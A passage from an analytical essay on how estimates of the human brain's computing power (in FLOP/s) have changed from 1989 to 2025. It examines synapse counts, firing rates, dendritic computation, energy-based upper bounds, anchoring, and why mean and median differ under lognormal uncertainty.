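| 1989 | Merkle | 10^13 to 10^16 | synapse count, retina, energy | populations and spikes |
| 1996 | Freitas | 10^14 | synapse count | spikes |
| 1996 | Malickas | 10^15 to 10^18 | synapse count | spikes |
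| 1998 | Moravec | 10^14 | retina | populations |
| 1998 | Sandberg | 10^16 | links between cortical columns | populations |
| 1998 | Bostrom | 10^17 | synapse count | spikes |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | synapse count | spikes |
| 2002 | Thagard | 10^23 | protein count | proteins |
| 2005 | Dix | 10^16 | synapse count | spikes |
| 2006 | Tuszynski | 10^28 | switching in microtubules | single molecules |
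| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18, 10^22, 10^25 | simulation cost | spikes, electrophysiology, metabolome |
| 2015 | Dettmers | at least 10^21 | convolutional model | dendrites |
| 2019 | Drexler | under 10^15 | comparison with AI tasks | overall function |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | mainly synapse count | spikes |
| 2025 | Zanichelli and colleagues | up to about 10^20 | simulation cost | spikes to five compartments |

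We can compare ranges with single numbers by taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. For Sandberg and Bostrom, we can use the middle of their three levels. If an author gives only a limit, we can use that limit.

- Up to 1999, the exponents are 14, 14, 14.5, 16, 16.3, 16.5 and 17, with a median of 16.
- From 2002 to 2015, they are 16, 21, 22, 23 and 28, with a median of 22.
- From 2019 to 2025, they are 15, 15 and 20, with a median of 15.

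The typical figure rose a millionfold and then fell by a factor of ten million. Someone who drew up this table in 2015 would have had good reason to suspect upward creep. Dividing the periods differently would change the size of the fall but not eliminate it. For example, moving Dettmers's estimate into the last group would make that group's median 17.5, still far below the middle group's.

### The estimates at the same level of detail

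Eight of the authors counted pulses at synapses. Their estimates, written as powers of ten and listed by date, have exponents of 16, 14, 16.5, 17, 16.3, 16, 18 and 15. The list includes only the synapse count from Merkle and only the spiking network from Sandberg and Bostrom. The median exponent is 16.25 for the first four and 16.15 for the last four. Individual estimates differ by up to four orders of magnitude, but the typical estimate stayed a little above 10^16 for three decades.

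Estimates that scale up from a task have not clearly risen over time. Merkle gave 10^12–10^14, then Moravec gave 10^14, and then Drexler gave less than 10^15. Drexler's figure is only an upper limit, so his best guess could be lower than Moravec's.

Estimates have fallen for models that treat groups of neurons as units. The population model in the 2008 report needs 10^15 operations per second, a tenth of Sandberg's 1998 figure for cortical columns. The two models are nearly the same, but the later one has a tenth of the connections.

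Estimates from models with dendrites or ion channels also seem to fall, from 10^22 in 2008 to 10^21 in 2015 and at most about 10^20 in 2025. But Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate uses 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 estimate uses five per neuron. That difference is more than enough to account for a hundredfold drop. The figure Bostrom scaled up from the Blue Brain project in 2005, 2 × 10^19, also doesn't fit a steady decline, because it is lower than the 2008 and 2015 estimates.

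A 2006 simulation is a closer comparison for the five-compartment model. Sandberg and Bostrom report that it had 22 million neurons of six compartments each, and that it ran on 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s of computing capacity for 5,942 seconds to reproduce one second of activity. Running it in real time would take about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and running 10^11 such neurons would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That last figure is slightly above the 2025 limit, but it includes any idle capacity.

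No other estimate is comparable with Thagard's or Tuszynski's, even at the levels where the 2008 survey places them. Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures for those levels are 10^27 and 10^43, which are 10^4 and 10^15 times higher, respectively. Two authors can evidently agree on the level and still count different things.

The rise after 2000 therefore came mostly from authors who modelled dendrites, proteins and molecules, and the fall came from Drexler and Carlsmith, who went back to overall function and pulses. The two figures in Kurzweil's 2005 book span part of this range. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) recounts that he got from 10^16 to 10^19 by allowing 1,000 calculations for each synaptic event.

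### How independent the estimates are

The table has only fifteen rows, and far fewer than fifteen independent estimates. Merkle cited Moravec's book and thanked both Moravec and Drexler for their comments. He later attended the workshop behind the report by Sandberg and Bostrom, who also have rows of their own. Kurzweil cited Moravec, and Dettmers started from Kurzweil's model. Carlsmith consulted Sandberg and Drexler. Zanichelli and colleagues took their definition of emulation from Sandberg and Bostrom, and cite Carlsmith for the view that five compartments can probably capture what dendrites compute.

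Later work has also reused the workshop's judgement about the level of detail. A forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that hosted the workshop, samples the level at random around the workshop's consensus, with electrophysiology near the middle. So its results are not new evidence that electrophysiology is the right level.

The eight synapse counts also use the same formula, so their agreement around 10^16 is little evidence for that figure. None of these authors sampled opinion systematically, and Carlsmith warned that the experts he spoke to were probably more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

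### Whether neuroscience keeps raising the figure

A common objection to forecasts based on the brain is that neuroscience keeps finding more computation in it, which keeps pushing back the date when machines will match it. Dettmers made this argument against Kurzweil, saying that he had relied on the neuroscience of 2005 and never updated his figure. Assuming that knowledge of the brain doubles every year, Dettmers calculated that the field knew about 0.1% as much in 2005 as it did in 2015. He listed recent findings that he thought raised the figure by many orders of magnitude, including spikes in dendrites, learning in neurons that don't fire, and neurons that alter their own genomes. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms society, was unlikely this century.

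If Dettmers was right, the estimates should have kept rising. His doubling rule implies that the field knew 32 times as much in 2020 as in 2015. Yet Carlsmith thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure Dettmers had called a lower bound. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still quoted the 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 for emulation. They called the requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary.

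Even in 2015, the discoveries did not push estimates beyond their existing range. The evidence on dendrites gave Dettmers a reason to prefer a finer level of detail than Kurzweil had used, but his estimate was a tenth of the 10^22 that Sandberg and Bostrom had listed for electrophysiology seven years earlier. They had also listed higher figures for proteins.

The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of level. Whenever researchers find that a finer process affects what neurons do, modellers have a reason to include it, and including it raises the estimate. The table fits this pattern up to 2015 but not afterwards. Research could also show that some details don't matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out which details matter by building thoroughly tested emulations of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies.

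The case for lower figures rests partly on engineering. Carlsmith found the arguments for going below his mechanistic range stronger than those for going above it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what human-level AI would need. It mentions a claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that such a system could run at human speed on ridiculously little computing power, but also a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher than the essay's own estimate.

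Dettmers had two replies to people who expect better algorithms than the brain's. First, he argued that evolution has optimised the brain exhaustively, because a species can only sustain as many neurons as it can feed. That is a reason to expect the brain to use calories efficiently, but a process that uses very little of a cell's energy may take a computer many operations, and a better program might not need to copy it. Second, he argued that their claim is unfalsifiable, since we can prove it by building such an algorithm but can never disprove it. His own claim that proteins and genes are essential has a similar weakness, because the only way to refute it is to build a program that does the brain's work without them.

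## What makes the estimates move

Estimates based on counting pulses at synapses differ by several orders of magnitude, but their median has hardly changed in three decades, even though their inputs have changed a great deal. Neuroscientists now think the average neuron fires about a hundred times less often than some forecasters assumed in the 1990s. Authors have also begun to allow for more computation each time a pulse arrives. These two changes have largely cancelled out.

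### The factors in the calculation

The table breaks Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate into its factors and sets them beside three older calculations of the same kind. The pulse rates are averages per synapse.

| Factor | Merkle, 1989 | Bostrom, 1998 | Kurzweil, 1999 | Carlsmith, low | Carlsmith, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Pulses per second | 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.1 | 1 |
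| Operations per pulse | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Total per second | 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Carlsmith's high figure is 10,000 times his low one. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and the FLOPs per pulse contribute a factor of a hundred. That last factor depends on how detailed a model has to be, so even exact counts of synapses and pulses would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

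Carlsmith calls his choices for the low and high ends of the range "neither principled nor fully independent," so they are less formal than they look. He started from one FLOP per pulse and noted that allowing a hundred times as many would cover several complications.

### Neurons and synapses

Most authors in the 1990s put the number of neurons in the brain at 100 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published counts ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling at 100 billion around 1991, with no clear study behind the number. In 2009 Azevedo and colleagues replaced that figure with 86 billion. They broke brain tissue down into loose cell nuclei and counted the ones that carried a marker protein found in neurons.

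The new figure is the average of only four brains, all from men. Goriely used the published statistics to work out the individual counts, which were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

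The dispute over the number of neurons hardly matters for estimates of computing power. Replacing 100 billion neurons with 86 billion lowers an estimate by 14%, and going from the top of Goriely's range to the bottom lowers it by less than 40%.

The number of synapses is less certain, and estimates of it have not clearly risen or fallen. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. Synapses are hard to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay shortly after death. A single author's figures can also conflict. Dettmers gave the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses in total, but an average of 25,000 per neuron in the cerebellum and at least 5,000 in the cerebrum. Those averages imply a total of at least 1.7 × 10^15, or about 170 times the total he gave.

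### Firing rates

The largest revision is to the firing rate, and the main argument for it is based on energy. After each pulse, a neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane, so the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published an energy budget for signalling in the brain's grey matter that used an average firing rate of four pulses per second. In 2003 Peter Lennie estimated from energy use that neurons in the human cortex average only 0.16 pulses per second.

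Lennie also tried assumptions that all understated the energy a pulse uses, and still got only 0.94 pulses per second. He estimated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Bostrom's calculation uses 100 pulses per second, more than fifty times the lower of those rates.

Direct recordings support the lower figures. Carlsmith reports that neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Older recordings probably overstated the average rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Some authors may also have mistaken peak rates for average ones, since neurons can fire more than 100 times a second when strongly stimulated.

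Carlsmith gives the energy argument the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 pulses per second. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him a rate of roughly 10 pulses per second, which would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10^18 FLOP/s. For that rate to be right, Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

### A 1990s calculation with present inputs

The table repeats Bostrom's calculation, changing one input at a time while keeping his 5,000 synapses per neuron and five operations per pulse.

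| Inputs | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 100 billion neurons, 100 pulses per second | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| 86 billion neurons, 100 pulses per second | 2.2 × 10^17 |
| 86 billion neurons, 1 pulse per second | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| 86 billion neurons, 0.16 pulses per second | 3.4 × 10^14 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 120 at one pulse per second, and about 730 at Lennie's rate. Nearly all of the fall comes from the firing rate. At one pulse per second, the same changes reduce the result of Kurzweil's 1999 calculation from 2 × 10^16 to 8.6 × 10^13, close to the 10^14 he later adopted using a different method.

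Carlsmith's range still reaches 10^17, the same round figure that Bostrom gave in 1998, but the inputs are different. Carlsmith's high case uses a hundredth of Bostrom's firing rate, twice as many synapses and twenty times as many operations per pulse. Comparing only the totals would hide how much the inputs changed in two decades.

### What one pulse costs

When a pulse reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage across the receiving neuron's membrane. The simplest model stores each synapse's strength as a number and adds it to the neuron's voltage whenever a pulse arrives. That addition takes one FLOP. Carlsmith cites a study that found a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Bostrom had allowed 5 bits, almost the same as the study's figure, but he counted each bit as a separate operation.

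A real pulse's effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds as ion channels open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs to reproduce this, plus at least 10 for learning. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers both and leaves some room for error.

These budgets assume that the program updates a synapse only when a pulse arrives. Updating every synapse once a millisecond, as Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network does, takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Neurons in the owl's hearing system can distinguish arrival times less than ten microseconds apart, and matching that precision throughout a human brain would take at least a hundred times as many updates. Carlsmith suspects that such cases make little difference to the total, because they are rare or depend on combining many less precise signals.

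### Computation in dendrites

A simple neuron model adds up all the inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In real neurons, the dendrites that carry those inputs can also fire pulses of their own. One study of living animals found that dendrites fired five to ten times as often as the cell bodies they were attached to. Those pulses take a lot of energy, which suggests that the brain uses them for something.

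The best-known evidence for a large computing requirement comes from a study by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, published in *Neuron* in 2021 after circulating as a preprint. They started with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, a large neuron with extensively branched dendrites. They fed random inputs to its synapses and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and its pulses to the millisecond. The network Carlsmith analysed had seven layers with 128 channels, or parallel filters, in each, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

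Most of the computation needed to reproduce the cell's behaviour came from its NMDA receptors. These receptors sit at many synapses and open fully only when the surrounding membrane is already active, so the effect of one input depends on others nearby. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could reproduce the cell's behaviour.

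Carlsmith calculated the running cost of the large network, and Beniaguev told him the result looked about right:

1. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps.
2. The other six layers take 3.4 million between them.
3. The total rounds up to 10 million steps per millisecond. At two FLOPs a step, that is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron.
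4. For 100 billion neurons, it comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Scaling up to 100 billion neurons treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of brain anatomy, puts only 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, where the most common cells have relatively few synapses. Applying the network only to the cortex gives about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is still high, because many cortical neurons are not pyramidal cells.

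Simulating a human neuron may take a larger network than the one Beniaguev's team used, because their simulated cell was based on a rat's. *Of mice and men*, a recent comparison of mouse and human brains, found that pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have significantly more dendritic branches in humans, and that neurons are less than a fifth as dense in the human temporal cortex as in the mouse's. A cubic millimetre of human tissue therefore has fewer but more elaborate cells, which makes it harder to choose between scaling by cell count and scaling by volume, the choice that moved Moravec's estimate.

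The network's size shows how hard the cell is to predict, not how much useful computing it does. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues described their network as an upper bound and thought a much smaller one might exist. They also proposed testing whether a living pyramidal cell could be taught to classify handwritten digits, which a network of that size can do. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cell could manage it.

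Less demanding predictions have needed far simpler models. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in another detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues reached over 90% accuracy with a model that added up the inputs and passed the total through one curve. These studies used different cells and inputs, so they don't refute the larger network, but they suggest that much of its size could come from the demand for millisecond precision.

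The structure of dendrites is also a reason to expect that modeling them takes only modestly more compute. Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who went on to lead the AI company Anthropic, argued that most dendritic computation amounts to adding up the inputs on each branch and applying a simple function to the sum. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and the function takes ten, then the neuron needs 1,010 FLOPs without branches. With ten branches that each process 100 inputs before passing their results to the cell body, it needs 1,120. A tree can't have more such branches than inputs, so the compute can rise at most about elevenfold.

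Amodei's argument works best for a program that processes all the inputs at every step. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one pulse per second, only one pulse arrives per millisecond on average. A program that counts pulses would use about one FLOP on that pulse, but might still have to recalculate every branch. Adding 100 branches could then multiply the computation required by 100 or more. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in working out when a neuron fires. He still thinks 10^17 FLOP/s is more than enough to work this out for the whole brain. It would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how ions flow through a neuron's membrane, for every neuron.

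### Learning and slow signals

The brain also changes as it learns, and an estimate of the compute needed for everything it can do has to include those changes. Common learning rules take little compute. A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories don't erase old ones, and Carlsmith estimates very loosely that such a synapse takes 2 to 30 times as much compute as one with a single variable.

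Several experts accepted 1 to 100 FLOPs per pulse for learning. Kording argued for a different starting point because the brain might also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. Counting those channels could raise the estimate well above Carlsmith's range.

Many other discoveries add little to the estimate, even if the processes are essential. Neuropeptides, chemical signals that drift between cells, can change how whole circuits behave. But a neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them, and each packet affects a population of cells. A program would therefore need to update their effects far less often than pulses reach synapses, which happens 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. Changes in the brain's structure are slower still. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that hold many of the synapses, appeared or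 disappeared over two weeks.

Glia, the brain's main non-neuronal cells, are a more serious candidate. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes track whether the animal's actions are failing and trigger a change in behaviour. But the whole brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each took as much computation to simulate as a neuron, the estimate would only double. The ratio varies by region. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a recent study that counted cells directly under a microscope, found 1.5 glia per neuron in the human temporal cortex. With equal computation per cell, that would multiply the estimate for the region by 2.5. Energy use suggests a smaller increase, since one estimate is that each non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

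Discoveries about the brain therefore raise the figure substantially only when the new process is fast, widespread and specific to individual cells or synapses. But the neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that fast and slow processes in the brain interact. If a program has to update all the slow variables as often as the fast ones, their slowness saves no computation.

### Redundancy and simpler substitutes

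Estimates fall if a few variables can capture what a group of neurons computes. In one analysis, about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. Noise may be part of the reason. A synapse's chance of releasing any neurotransmitter when a pulse arrives ranges from less than 10% to more than 90%, so the brain may use many unreliable cells to represent one quantity that a digital computer could store once. Carlsmith thought that modeling groups of neurons with fewer variables might allow much smaller compute budgets than his, and he put this possibility at the top of his list for further work.

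A program may also be able to replace a whole circuit. Locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and its membrane and dendrites seem to carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. A computer could do these operations directly. In crabs and their relatives, a circuit of about 30 neurons keeps the stomach muscles moving in rhythm. Simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit showed that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. Marder, an expert on the circuit, warned that its biological details help it change smoothly between rhythms, and that most computer models fail to reproduce these smooth changes.

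An estimate based on counting a system's parts can be far too high, as the V100 chip shows. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. A similar count for the brain may not be too high by as much, and Carlsmith could not say how large a correction to make.

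### Anchoring and overconfidence

Estimates depend on earlier estimates as well as on evidence, because people tend to stay close to a number they already know. Psychologists call this anchoring. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example in his 1974 talk *Cargo Cult Science*. Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge with falling drops of oil and got a value slightly too low, because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later physicists' results rose a little at a time, instead of going straight to the correct value, until they levelled off. Feynman's explanation was that physicists looked harder for a mistake when their result was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

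This is number creep with a known cause. It is harder to identify in estimates of the brain because nobody knows the correct value. But some inputs clearly stay in use after the evidence no longer supports them. In 2015, Dettmers criticised Kurzweil for relying on old neuroscience, yet his own essay used an average firing rate of 200 pulses per second, twelve years after Lennie's paper. Textbooks and papers repeated for years that the brain has ten glia for every neuron, until better counts gave a ratio of about one to one. Goriely warns that the figure of 86 billion neurons has acquired the same kind of authority. More than 3,000 papers have cited the study behind it, and every repetition can bias later work.

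Published error bars are also often too narrow. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of measurements and recommended values for quantities such as the speed of light, and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. A scientist can calculate the uncertainty from scatter in the readings, but has to judge how large a hidden fault in the method might be.

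Goriely compared two neuron-count studies whose confidence intervals meet only at 73 billion neurons, although both groups claimed to follow the same procedure. Differences in age, sex or brain size might explain the gap, but so might differences in how the laboratories cut and prepared the tissue. Neither interval accounts for errors from cutting and preparation, because each reflects only the variation between brains within one study.

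Expert judgement has similar problems. Carlsmith found that some experts treated simple neuron models as the default and wanted proof that anything more was necessary, while others started from the cell's full complexity and wanted proof that anything could be left out. With so little evidence either way, the starting point largely determines the answer. Many of the experts admitted that views on the subject, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling, training or wanting their research to matter.

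### The charge of convenient dates

Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 for human-level AI even after lowering his figure for the brain, so he had no need to adjust the figure to suit the date. He is the most obvious target for critics, who sometimes accuse forecasters of choosing a figure that puts human-level AI within their lifetimes.

Sceptics are open to the same suspicion. Dettmers said at the start of his essay that his estimate would help show that a singularity this century was unlikely. Authors normally state their conclusions first, so this doesn't show that he worked backwards from the answer. Carlsmith's sources had interests too. He took the model of one FLOP per pulse and the argument about branching dendrites from Amodei, an AI researcher. Readers can check both arguments, but an adviser with different interests might have suggested different ones.

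Moravec raised his figure twice and moved his dates later by decades, which counts against the charge that forecasters lowered their estimates to get earlier dates. The best evidence against it is that Bostrom and Kurzweil used firing rates that now look at least a hundred times too high, an error that made their hardware dates later. Bostrom did leave out a factor of ten for the timing of signals, but including it would have delayed his upper date by only a few years, so he had little to gain by omitting it.

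## What an error bar of several orders of magnitude says

A range such as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s may cover answers to several different questions, one person's uncertainty about a single question, the gap between a lower bound and an upper bound, or the spread of all published estimates. Some published ranges can fairly be read as error bars, with the true value probably inside and most likely near the middle, but reading others that way is seriously misleading.

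### Four kinds of range

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the three levels of detail favoured at their workshop run from 10^18 to 10^25. Each figure is for simulating the brain at a different level, so someone who decides that a spiking network is enough should use 10^18 and ignore 10^25. Only evidence about which level is necessary would narrow the range, and even a perfect count of the brain's synapses would not provide that. The workshop's consensus on the necessary level came from an informal poll, and Carlsmith suspects that there were strong selection effects on who attended.

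A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. If someone is 90% sure that a particular kind of brain model needs between 10^12 and 10^19 FLOP/s, that range has a probability attached, and new evidence should change the estimate. Two people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

An upper bound is a value that the true figure cannot exceed if the argument for it is sound. Carlsmith derives several from the brain's energy supply. If each necessary FLOP erases at least one bit, the bound is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each erases eight bits, as when two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, the bound is about 10^21. Today's digital circuits erase about 500 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, and at that rate the bound would be 10^19. Another bound is based on ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The brain can use at most about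 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which gives a bound of 2 × 10^19. The smaller upper bounds are more informative, but they rest on more assumptions.

A bound doesn't show which of the values it allows are more likely. A ceiling of 7 × 10^21 is no reason to think 10^21 more likely than 10^14. Combining a floor with a ceiling can also produce a misleadingly narrow range. Dettmers called 10^21 a lower bound, which together with the highest energy ceiling would limit estimates for the brain to a factor-of-seven range. But that range holds only if both arguments are right, and Carlsmith thinks the brain's figure is probably a million times lower than Dettmers's bound.

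Many ranges that look like bounds are really low and high cases, which an author gets by choosing cautious inputs and then generous ones. Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex shows how much choice there can be:

1. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s.
2. The program is less capable than human vision, so he multiplies by 10 in the low case and by 1,000 in the high case.
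3. He supposes that classifying images takes up 10% of the visual cortex's capacity in the low case, and 1% of the capacity of V1, its first stage, in the high case.
4. Scaling up by each region's share of the brain's neurons gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s in the low case and 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 in the high case.

He admits that the inputs are "very made-up" and that the factor of 1,000 is not an upper limit. The true value could easily be outside the range, and he doesn't say how likely it is to be inside.

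A low-to-high range may also leave out the most doubtful step. AI Impacts estimated the brain's internal traffic, then used the ratio of FLOP/s to traffic in eight supercomputers to convert this to 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two ends differ by a factor of about 36, which reflects uncertainty in the traffic estimate but not in the conversion, although AI Impacts had not investigated whether the ratio is similar in brains.

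### Why 10^12 to 10^28 is not a confidence interval

The widest range in circulation, AI Impacts' 10^12 to 10^28, spans the lowest to the highest of the published opinions listed on its page.

A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value nine times out of ten if researchers repeated it on fresh data. The range from the lowest to the highest published estimate has no such guarantee, because the authors were not a random sample of unbiased estimators and many of them used one another's numbers. More data normally narrows a confidence interval, but adding another paper can only widen this range or leave it unchanged. One unusual estimate can move either end by several orders of magnitude.

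The two ends of the range also describe different quantities, since Merkle scaled up from the retina and Tuszynski counted switching events in microtubules. Unlike a dispute about a room's temperature, their disagreement couldn't be settled by measuring a single quantity more accurately.

Even the top figure is uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, which AI Impacts reproduced, lists Tuszynski's 2006 estimate as 10^28, but Carlsmith's literature review gives the same work as 10^21. With Carlsmith's figure, the highest estimate on the AI Impacts page would be the 10^25 for copying the brain's metabolism, and the range would shrink by three orders of magnitude without any new knowledge about the brain. The range could just as easily grow. In a 2018 video, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain project, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4 ×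 10^29 FLOP/s.

The range from 10^12 to 10^28 shows what people have claimed. It doesn't imply that 10^20, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is the best estimate, or that 10^27 and 10^13 are equally plausible.

### Carlsmith's credences

Carlsmith, unusually, published probabilities. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%.

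His appendix gives finer probabilities for a narrower question, the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a particular type of brain model. The model must perform the brain's tasks and have a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse. These units and connections must play roughly the same role in performing those tasks as their counterparts in the brain, but the units can have further internal structure.

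| FLOP/s needed | Credence | Some of his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% | there may be fewer pulses than he assumed, or each may take less than one FLOP |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% | the usual method of counting one operation per pulse leads here |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% | this allows another factor of 100 for learning, dendrites and other complications |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% | neurons may need very large models, or synapses may need updating at every time step |
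| Above 10^21 | about 5% | the energy arguments, or the experts who accept them, may be wrong |

The first two rows add up to a 45% chance that 10^15 is enough, which is lower than the headline judgement of "more likely than not" because the appendix excludes programs that take shortcuts, such as replacing thousands of neurons with a few variables. The headline judgement allows any program. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is more than the job requires, so he should be more confident that 10^15 is enough when shortcuts are allowed. It is therefore a mistake to quote the 45% as his overall probability that 10^15 is enough to match the brain.

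The rows also differ in width. The band from 10^15 to 10^17 has 15% of the probability per order of magnitude (30% over two), while the band from 10^17 to 10^21 has 5% (20% over four). A chart showing only the ranges would make the second band look twice as important as the first.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative, because they were still changing in the final stages of the project as he found new evidence and weighed considerations differently. He also admits that the model's second condition, about similar roles, is imprecise. Part of the 5% at the top reflects his doubts about what the question means rather than about the brain.

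### The mean and the median

A lognormal distribution is the simplest way to express this kind of uncertainty mathematically. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal curve, so the median is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Suppose the median is 10^15 FLOP/s and the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude. Then there is a 68% chance that the true figure is between 10^13 and 10^17, and a 90% chance that it is between about 5 × 10^11 and 2 × 10^18.

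The median of this distribution is 10^15, but the mean is about 4 × 10^19. The mean is so much larger because an overestimate raises it far more than an underestimate by the same factor lowers it. Take three equally likely values of 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17. Their median is 10^15, but their mean is 3.4 × 10^16, nearly all of which comes from the largest value. Making the smallest value a thousand times smaller would not visibly change the mean.

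For a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude, the mean divided by the median is exp[(s × ln 10)² / 2], or about 10 to the power of 1.15 s². This ratio grows very quickly as s increases.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Width of the 90% range (orders of magnitude) | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 40,000 |
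| 3 | 9.9 | 20 billion |

With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, there is only about a 1% chance that the true figure is as high as the mean, even though the mean is the "expected" requirement in the statistical sense.

The lognormal curve fits the lower half of Carlsmith's credences well. With a median of 10^15 and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, it puts 16% below 10^13, where he has 15%. It fits the upper end badly, giving a 0.1% chance of more than 10^21 where he gives 5%. His mean is therefore even further above his median than the curve's mean is. The top band alone contributes at least 5% of 10^21, so his mean is at least 5 × 10^19. It has no definite value because the band has no upper edge. If the values in that band were around 10^24 instead of 10^21, the mean would rise about a thousandfold and the median would not change.

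Averaging published figures has the same problem. The fifteen dated estimates from 1989 to 2025, counting one figure for each, have a raw average of about 7 × 10^26. Removing Tuszynski's estimate lowers that average to 8 × 10^21, a factor of more than 80,000. The median falls only from 2 × 10^16 to about 1.4 × 10^16.

Quantiles avoid this problem. For Carlsmith's brain model, the 75th percentile is 10^17 FLOP/s, meaning the true figure has a 75% chance of falling below that value. The 95th percentile is 10^21 FLOP/s. Readers also need these numbers to judge whether a given machine is big enough. The mean would matter to someone who had promised to pay for however many FLOP/s turned out to be necessary, because rare, enormous bills would dominate the expected cost.

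These objections don't apply to using an average firing rate. The total number of pulses per second in the brain is the number of neurons multiplied by their mean rate, so a few very active cells should count for a lot. Averaging over neurons differs from averaging over guesses because the neurons all exist at once, while at most one of the guesses is right.

### Combining uncertain factors

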